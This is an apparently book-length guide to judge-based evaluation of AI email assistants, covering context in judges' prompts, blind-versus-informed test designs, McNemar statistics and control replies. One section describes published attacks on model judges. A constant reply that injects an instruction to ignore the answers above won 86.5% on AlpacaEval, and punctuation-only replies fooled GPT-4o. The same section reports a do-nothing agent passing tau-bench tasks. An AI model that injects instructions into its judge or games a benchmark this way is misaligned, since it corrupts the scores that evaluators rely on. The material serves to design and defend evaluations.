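*The Judge is Part of the Experiment* tested this by having judges rate identical answers from 1 to 5 with and without the statements of six simulated peers. On questions about common misconceptions, Mistral 7B tended to give higher ratings when all the peers were right and lower ratings when they were all wrong. Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini shifted in the opposite direction, and Qwen2.5 7B hardly changed. Averaging these judges' ratings might show little effect, because the shifts would partly cancel out.

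One possible explanation is that some judges took the peers' agreement as evidence for an answer, while others used a correct peer's answer as a standard and marked down anything less complete. The experiment doesn't separate these two effects. The peers also gave only short opinions, whereas a real discussion may contain evidence the judge needs.

Reliable evidence had a much clearer effect. When the judges saw the correct answer, the gap between their average ratings of known-correct and known-wrong answers grew from 1.59 to 3.30 points. The paper suggests having a judge first rate the answer without the discussion, then report whether seeing the discussion changes the rating. This is a form of staged disclosure. With a model judge, the organizer can run the two stages as separate prompts so that the first verdict doesn't influence the second.

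In Maria's case, the judge doesn't need to see someone else's note calling the first reply "much nicer". If that note also mentions that the office has corrected its figures, the organizer can tell the judge about the correction and leave out the opinion.

### A checklist for the judge's prompt

An organizer comparing two assistants on emails like Maria's can check the prompt against this list:

1. Include the request and any earlier messages that could change the best reply, even if they come from another thread.
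2. Include the system prompt, policies and house rules that applied to the task. Quote the relevant rules exactly, and remove anything that identifies the system. If the two assistants had different system prompts, show the judge the company's own rules instead, so that it holds both replies to the same standard.
3. Include the documents and data that a good reply had to respect. If the assistants retrieved different passages, combine them without showing which assistant found which, and add any important passage that both missed.
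4. If the material is too long, select the parts that bear on the request or on either reply. Someone who knows the case should check a sample of these selections.
5. Describe the reader and the purpose of the reply, but don't guess at preferences that nobody has recorded.
6. State what would make a reply unacceptable, and which requirement comes first when two conflict. For Maria, keeping to the agreement matters more than a friendly tone.
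7. Include a reference answer only when the task has one correct answer.
8. Leave out other judges' verdicts, earlier scores and comments about which reply is better.
9. Ask the judge to cite the rule or passage behind each serious complaint. It should mark claims that it can't check as unsupported, and be able to answer "tie" or "can't tell".
10. Before using the prompt, try it on a few pairs for which changing one fact or rule should reverse the verdict. If the verdict stays the same, the judge may not be using the context.

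## Testing whether an evaluation rewards ignorance of context

An organizer can measure how much context affects judges' verdicts by having judges compare the same pairs of texts with and without a brief or prompt that supplies it. This takes about twice as many judgments as an ordinary blind evaluation, and a few hundred pairs are usually enough.

### The main test

Suppose a company suspects that judges who see only the latest message, as with Maria's email, underrate replies that draw on earlier threads. It can test this in six steps:

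1. Draw a random sample of real emails, including those that depend on earlier correspondence.
2. Have one assistant reply to each email twice, once with the earlier correspondence and once without it. Keep the model, instructions and length limit the same, so that neither reply can win because a better writer produced it.
3. Remove any labels and put the two replies in random order.
4. Ask judges which reply is better, showing them only the latest message.
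5. Ask the same question about the same replies, showing judges the earlier correspondence as well.
6. Calculate the context-aware reply's win rate in each condition, and subtract the first from the second.

The question should have the same wording in both conditions, with no extra checklist for informed judges like the one Malaviya and colleagues used.

The closest published example is from Hong and colleagues, who compared chatbot replies written with and without a user profile. Hiding the profile from the judge favored the replies that ignored it.

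An organizer who has already compared two different assistants can run a simpler version of the test by having informed judges re-judge a random sample of the pairs. This will show whether the winner changes, but not why the verdicts change, because the assistants may differ in many ways.

### The same judges or separate groups

The same people can judge each pair twice, first without the context and then with it. They can't do it in reverse order, because they can't deliberately forget the context once they've read it. Every judgment made with the context therefore comes second, when the judge has already read both replies and may be more practiced or more tired.

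The first verdict can also influence the second. Some judges will stick to their original choice to seem consistent, which makes the context look less important than it is. Others will guess that the organizer expects them to change their minds. *ContextRef* (Kreiss, Zelikman and colleagues, 2023) had people rate descriptions of Wikipedia images before and after seeing the image, and showed them their first rating during the second so they could decide whether to keep it. This probably prevents some accidental changes, but it also makes it easier to leave the rating alone.

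Seeing the context for one pair can also affect how a judge compares later pairs. A judge who learns from several threads that "as agreed" was accurate may begin to trust the phrase in pairs whose threads they haven't seen. Judges should therefore finish all the comparisons without context before they see any context.

Using a separate group of judges for each condition avoids these problems. Malaviya and colleagues showed each person a single request under one randomly chosen condition. But the groups may differ in taste, so the organizer needs more judges and must assign them at random.

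A compromise is to split the pairs into two halves and the judges into two groups. One group judges the first half without context and then the second half with it. The other group judges the second half without context and then the first half with it. Each judge works in both conditions but never sees the same pair twice. Both groups still judge with context last, so fatigue and practice could have some effect.

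Separate groups or divided halves are usually best for measuring the size of the shift. Having the same judges decide twice, as in staged disclosure, is better for finding out why verdicts change, since only someone who has changed their mind can explain why. An organizer who uses that design to measure the shift should also have a few judges decide again with no new information. If the context-aware reply gains 3 points in that group, a second look alone adds about 3 points.

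This is easier with model judges, because the organizer can use the same model in both conditions and start a new prompt each time, so nothing carries over from one judgment to the next.

### A worked example

Suppose the company tests 200 pairs and does not allow ties. The context-aware reply wins 84 comparisons when judges don't see the context and 124 when they do. The table shows what happened to each pair.

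| | Wins with context | Loses with context | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wins without context** | 64 | 20 | 84 |
| **Loses without context** | 60 | 56 | 116 |
| **Total** | 124 | 76 | 200 |

The context-aware reply's win rate rises from 42% to 62% because the verdict changed on 80 pairs, 60 in its favor and 20 against it.

The standard error of the shift is √(60 + 20 − (60 − 20)²/200)/200, or about 4.2 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of just over 8 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 12 to 28 points.

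McNemar's test checks whether changes in the two directions are more unequal than chance would explain. Its statistic is z = (60 − 20)/√(60 + 20), or about 4.5. If the context made no difference, a value that far from zero would occur less than once in 100,000 tests.

The total number of changed verdicts is much weaker evidence, because people often change their choices without learning anything new, as the memory study showed. Those changes should be about equally common in both directions, but here three times as many verdicts moved toward the context-aware reply as away from it.

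Both win rates are also far enough from 50% that chance is unlikely to explain either. The company can therefore conclude that blind judges preferred the reply that informed judges liked less. If the win rates had been 55% blind and 75% informed, the shift would have been the same size, but both groups would have preferred the same reply, the blind judges by a smaller margin.

These calculations treat the pairs as independent. If one person judged 50 of them, or 30 came from the same thread, the true uncertainty is larger. The company can allow for this by repeatedly resampling whole judges or whole threads and recalculating the shift each time.

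Detecting a smaller shift requires more pairs. If 40% of verdicts change, the company needs roughly 300 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point shift.

### When nothing changes, or the tailored text still loses

A shift near zero has several possible explanations. The emails may not depend on earlier correspondence, or the assistant may have ignored the correspondence and written nearly the same reply twice. The judges may not have read the thread. Gains on some emails may also have canceled out losses on others. The company can check for this by labeling each email according to how much its best reply depends on context.

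The test may also have been too small. If 30 of 200 verdicts move toward the context-aware reply and 28 move away, the shift is 1 point, but the 95% interval runs from about −6 to +8 points. The company could rule out a shift of 20 points but not one of 7.

Sometimes the context-aware reply loses in both conditions. The assistant may have used the context badly, or the judges may favor longer or warmer replies whether or not they know the context. To help decide between these explanations, the company can ask Maria and the other people who sent the original emails which replies they prefer.

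The context-aware reply can also do worse once judges see the context. In that case, the tailoring probably impressed judges who couldn't check it. For example, a reply that ends "as agreed" looks well informed until the judge reads the thread and finds no agreement.

### Controls

A few deliberately faulty or altered texts can show which of these explanations is right. The organizer can mix them in with the ordinary pairs so that judges don't treat them differently. The table lists the results a sound evaluation should produce.

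| Comparison | Without context | With context |
|---|---|---|
| Text for the right context v. text for a wrong one | About even | Right context wins |
| Text for a wrong context v. generic text | Varies | Generic text usually wins |
| Generic text with a mention of the context v. the same text without it | Varies | No clear preference |
| Text that uses the context without mentioning it v. generic text | Varies | Text that uses it wins |
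| Constant reply v. any real reply | Constant reply loses | Constant reply loses |

The company can make a reply for the wrong context by giving the assistant someone else's thread. If that thread contains an agreement to leave out the appendix, the assistant might write, "Will do, by Wednesday noon. No appendix, as agreed." A judge who has read only Maria's latest message can't tell whether this or the reply about regional slides is right, so each should win about half the time. If the correct reply clearly wins more often, the request or the replies reveal some of the context. An informed judge should reject the appendix reply, and one who doesn't is probably rewarding any reply that looks tailored.

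The wrong context should be plausible, because an unrelated one, such as a thread about catering, would produce a reply that anyone could reject. *Less Is Personal* (2026) tested personalized writing with several kinds of replacement, from another user's whole profile to single records matched to the original in content and relevance. Matched records are a harder test because the text stays on topic and only the person it is based on is wrong.

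Without such a control, an organizer can mistake general improvement for a better fit. *FocusGen* (2026) had 27 people judge images that a system had repeatedly revised to suit their tastes. The paper acknowledges that, without a generic critic or a comparison between people, the experiment can't show whether the images came to suit each person or just got better.

Organizers can give the wrong context to the judge instead of the writer. A study by He and colleagues did this by having a model predict a person's verdicts from examples of other people's verdicts instead of that person's own. With one example, it hardly mattered whose verdict the model saw, but the right person's examples became more useful as their number grew. In Hong and colleagues' experiment, having the right profile accounted for 66% of the shift for users classed as expressive but only 34% for those classed as silent,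 so an average can hide groups for whom the context has little effect.

An evaluation can agree with people's ratings and still fail these checks. Kreiss and colleagues examined programs that score image descriptions and found that most had a correlation of about 0.4 with human ratings. They then altered the material in ways that should have lowered the scores, such as swapping the articles the images appeared in. None of the programs passed all the checks, although further training helped.

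#### Text that only mentions the context

To test for name-dropping, the company can add a mention of the thread to a generic reply and change nothing else. The first reply to Maria might begin, "Following up on our earlier thread about the survey," and then promise the regional slides as before. An informed judge should see that the new version makes the same mistake as the original. If judges prefer the new version, they are rewarding the mention.

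The company should also include replies that use the context without mentioning it. For example, "You'll have the deck by noon on Wednesday, with the overall results and a short summary" leaves out the regional figures without saying so. An informed judge should prefer this reply to the one that promises those figures. If the judge favors only replies that mention the agreement, assistants will learn to mention agreements whether or not doing so helps the reader.

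Varying how much irrelevant context the writer receives is also useful. *Beyond Preference Following* (2026) has models answer the same request with no profile, with only the relevant preference, with other writing preferences added, and then with unrelated personal details added as well. If a judge's scores rise when the writer receives the unrelated details, the judge probably rewards personal touches whether or not they are relevant.

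#### Replies that never change

The simplest control is a reply that ignores the request, such as "Thanks for your message! I'll look into this and get back to you soon." It will occasionally beat a very bad reply, but it should never do well. If it wins none of 50 comparisons, its true win rate could still be as high as about 6%, or about 1.5% if it wins none of 200.

*Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020), Google's paper on its chatbot Meena, describes a control of this kind. The control, GenericBot, answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Crowd workers found 70% of its replies sensible, compared with 62% for DialoGPT, a real chatbot.

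The workers could see the conversation, but they only had to decide whether each reply made sense, and "I don't know" usually does. The researchers therefore also asked whether each sensible reply was specific to the conversation. None of GenericBot's were, compared with 39% of DialoGPT's. Averaging the two measures put DialoGPT ahead, 51% to 35%.

A question about specificity may reward name-dropping. Adiwardana and colleagues' example of a specific reply to "I love tennis" mentions Roger Federer. An organizer who adds such a question should also run the name-dropping control.

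Four years later, *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) reported a constant reply that won far more often. The paper tested "null models", programs that give the same output to every request, on benchmarks with model judges. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares each answer with one from GPT-4, the best null model had a win rate of 86.5% after the benchmark's correction for length, compared with 57.5% for the best verified real model.

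The successful reply imitated the layout of the judge's prompt and did not win simply by being bland. It contained an instruction to ignore the answers above, followed by a fake request to output nothing and two empty answers. The judge apparently compared those instead, and the researchers designed the text to win in either position. This version won 76.8% of the time, and adding a prefix found by automated search raised this to 86.5%. Without the length correction, which favored the reply because it was short, the version with the prefix won 76.9% of the time. Constant replies that contained only self-praise or an instruction to choose them won less than 1% of the time.

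The attack therefore reveals a security weakness more than a problem with missing context. But it also shows that a system can achieve a high win rate without reading the request, let alone the context. An organizer who uses a model judge should test both an ordinary constant reply and one that contains instructions to the judge.

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) later found the same weakness elsewhere. GPT-4o falsely approved replies consisting only of punctuation, such as a colon, up to 35% of the time. Judges that the researchers had trained to resist such replies almost never accepted them.

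Tests that check results with a program need this control too. τ-bench gives AI agents customer-service tasks, some deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that can't be changed. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o passed 35%. On the impossible tasks, the scoring program checked only that the booking data had stayed the same. On a few other tasks, it also passed an agent that copied out the whole database, because the required words were somewhere in the output.

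The control is becoming routine. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that an empty run passes 5 of τ-bench's 115 retail tasks. *MultiVerse* (2026), a newer test of AI agents, includes an agent that sends one fixed, uninformative reply and then stops. That agent passed none of 397 tasks.

### Removing a chatbot's earlier replies

*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) comes close to the main test, although its purpose was different. Chatbots normally receive the whole conversation, including their own earlier replies, each time they answer, and the study tested whether they need it. Four models continued 350 real conversations with the full history and with several shorter versions. In one version, the models received all the user's messages but only a placeholder for each earlier reply.

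GPT-5 compared the answers while seeing the whole conversation, and rated those written without the earlier replies modestly lower in quality than those written with the full history. The researchers worried that a long history might distract it, so they repeated the comparison with only the user's messages visible. The answers written without the earlier replies then often did about as well as the others.

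Hiding the earlier replies from the judge helped the writer that hadn't seen them, as the argument about averages predicts. While 36% of later messages could be understood on their own, about a third referred back to the conversation without saying exactly what to change. For example, one user asked for references and later complained that "the second one is not working". Without the earlier reply, neither a writer nor a judge can tell which reference the user meant.

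The researchers may also be right to worry, since a judge that sees the earlier replies might favor answers that resemble them. Their comparison can't separate these explanations. A control that gave the judge earlier replies from a different conversation would help, because those replies could distract the judge without informing it.

The earlier replies sometimes made the answers worse. A model judge found that 104 of 729 GPT-5.2 answers carried over errors or habits from them. In a similar case, another model had been writing code, and when the user asked it to reflect on the existing version, it wrote a new one. Huang and colleagues then replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length and had GPT-5.2 answer again. Where the judge had flagged one of the most common types of problem, the new answer did not have it.

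They also used a test that didn't depend on a judge's opinion. The models solved 103 school math problems whose details the user revealed gradually, and accuracy improved when the models couldn't see their own earlier replies. This shows that a model can produce worse answers with more context, and that an evaluation favoring answers written with less context may be correct. It doesn't show what happens when the user refers to something the model said, because the user's messages contained all the necessary facts.

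### Changing the situation so that the better reply changes

Another way to test a judge is to keep the texts the same and change the situation. In *PairPref*, Lu, Wu and Zhang (2026) built 1,227 tests of this kind for AI assistants. Each has one stored preference, one request, four possible replies and two situations. The preference should guide the reply in only one of the two situations.

In one example, a user who likes extremely spicy food asks what to order at a noodle restaurant. In the first situation, the user is eating alone, so the hottest dish is a good choice. In the second, the user will share the bowl with someone who has been hiccuping since trying the table sauce, so a mild soup is better.

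Claude Opus 5, the best of eight models, chose the appropriate reply in both situations for 66.4% of the pairs, and Grok 4.6 did so for 23.6%. Lu and colleagues also hid the situation from five of the models. With the situation visible, these models chose the reply that followed the preference 54 to 58 percentage points more often when following it was appropriate than when it wasn't. With the situation hidden, the difference almost disappeared, and they followed the preference more than 80% of the time in both cases. A judge that knows a user's tastes but not the user's situation may likewise favor the reply that matches those tastes.

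Hiding the stored preference instead left a difference of 28 to 37 points, so the situation and the wording of the replies must have revealed part of the answer. An organizer who shows judges several kinds of context should remove them one at a time, or a judge may seem to use context it doesn't need.

The models did much worse when they had to write their own replies. Both replies suited their situations in only 3.6% to 18.3% of the scored pairs. In 71% to 92%, the model followed the preference both times. A generator that is given the context may therefore still use it badly, which is one reason a text written with the context can lose when the judges know the context too.

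The company could build similar tests from its own emails. For Maria's email, it could keep both replies and write a second thread in which the office has corrected its figures and Maria asks for the regional slides. The first reply should then win. Even 50 such pairs would expose a judge that always favors the short reply or the reply that says "as agreed".

### Checking informed verdicts against outcomes

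The main test measures how much the context changes verdicts, but informed judges can also be wrong. They may lack a crucial message, misread a thread or give too much credit for tailoring. The organizer may also be wrong about the right answer. Two people checked 200 of PairPref's tests after the researchers had revised more than half of them. In 16 tests, both thought the preference applied in the situation where the label said it didn't, and didn't apply where the label said it did. In 20 of the 400 situations, both found none of the four replies acceptable.

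Another PairPref example shows how hard it can be to decide whether a response suits its context. A user who drinks only hand-poured coffee is at a market with just enough credit for coffee from a self-serve urn. Claude Opus 5 advised skipping the urn, spending the credit on food and walking to another café. A model judge decided that this didn't suit the situation. But someone who won't drink any other coffee might have been grateful for the advice, and only the user could say whether they were.

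Outcomes offer a check that doesn't depend on another judge's opinion. For the email assistants, the company could record three things:

- **Edits:** whether the sender had to correct a fact or a broken agreement before sending the reply.
- **Use:** whether the sender used the draft at all.
- **Task success:** whether Maria got the right slides without having to write back.

Suppose the company gives senders one of the assistant's two drafts at random for each of 400 emails. Senders have to make a serious correction to 10% of the drafts that informed judges preferred and 25% of those they rejected. For the context-blind judges, the figures are 18% and 17%. Only the informed verdicts then predict serious corrections, which the company cares about. The drafts are assigned at random because senders who could choose would probably pick the better draft for the hardest emails. Senders should still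 approve every reply so that Maria doesn't receive a bad one because of the test.

Each of these measures has weaknesses. People edit drafts to suit their own style, so the company should count serious corrections separately from changes of wording. People may leave drafts unused because they lack time, as may have happened with the medical drafts. A sender who has forgotten the agreement won't correct the promise of regional slides, so the company also needs to find out what happened at Thursday's meeting.

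When a program can check the result, as in Kumar and colleagues' revision experiments, the company can use larger samples. But these checks cover only part of what makes a text good, and τ-bench shows that they can reward an agent for doing nothing.

If informed verdicts conflict with outcomes, the organizer should read those cases before deciding which to trust. The judges may have noticed a rude reply that no outcome measure recorded, or they may have penalized a blunt reply that solved the problem.

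### Common symptoms and fixes

An organizer can use this table to decide what to check first. Several causes can be present at once, so it is best to fix one and then rerun the test.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| The context-aware text loses without context and wins with it | Judges lacked the information they needed | Use informed verdicts, and don't rely on the earlier win rate |
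| The context-aware text wins both times, but by more with context | The blind evaluation understated its lead | Keep the ranking, and report the informed win rate |
| No shift, and informed judges accept text for the wrong context | Judges aren't using the context | Shorten the brief, or ask judges to cite the relevant passage |
| No shift, and informed judges reject text for the wrong context | The items don't depend on context, or the writer ignored it | Label the items, and read some of the pairs |
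| The context-aware text loses both times | The writer misuses the context, or judges prefer length or warmth | Ask the requesters, and match the texts for length |
| The context-aware text does worse once judges see the context | Its tailoring is wrong or only for show | Check its claims against the context |
| A generic text gains from a mention of the context | Judges reward name-dropping | Ask which text serves the reader better, and include texts that use the context silently |
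| Judges without context can pick out the text for the right context | The request or the texts reveal the context | Use a more plausible wrong context, and look for clues in the wording |
| A constant reply wins more than a few comparisons | The question is too lenient, or the reply is manipulating a model judge | Reword the question, and secure the judge's prompt |
| Many verdicts change, but equally in both directions | Judges are inconsistent, or context helps on some items and hurts on others | Have some judges repeat the task without new information, and report results by type of item |
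| Informed verdicts don't predict outcomes | Judges lack part of the context, or the outcome measure is poor | Read the cases where they disagree, and add a second outcome measure |
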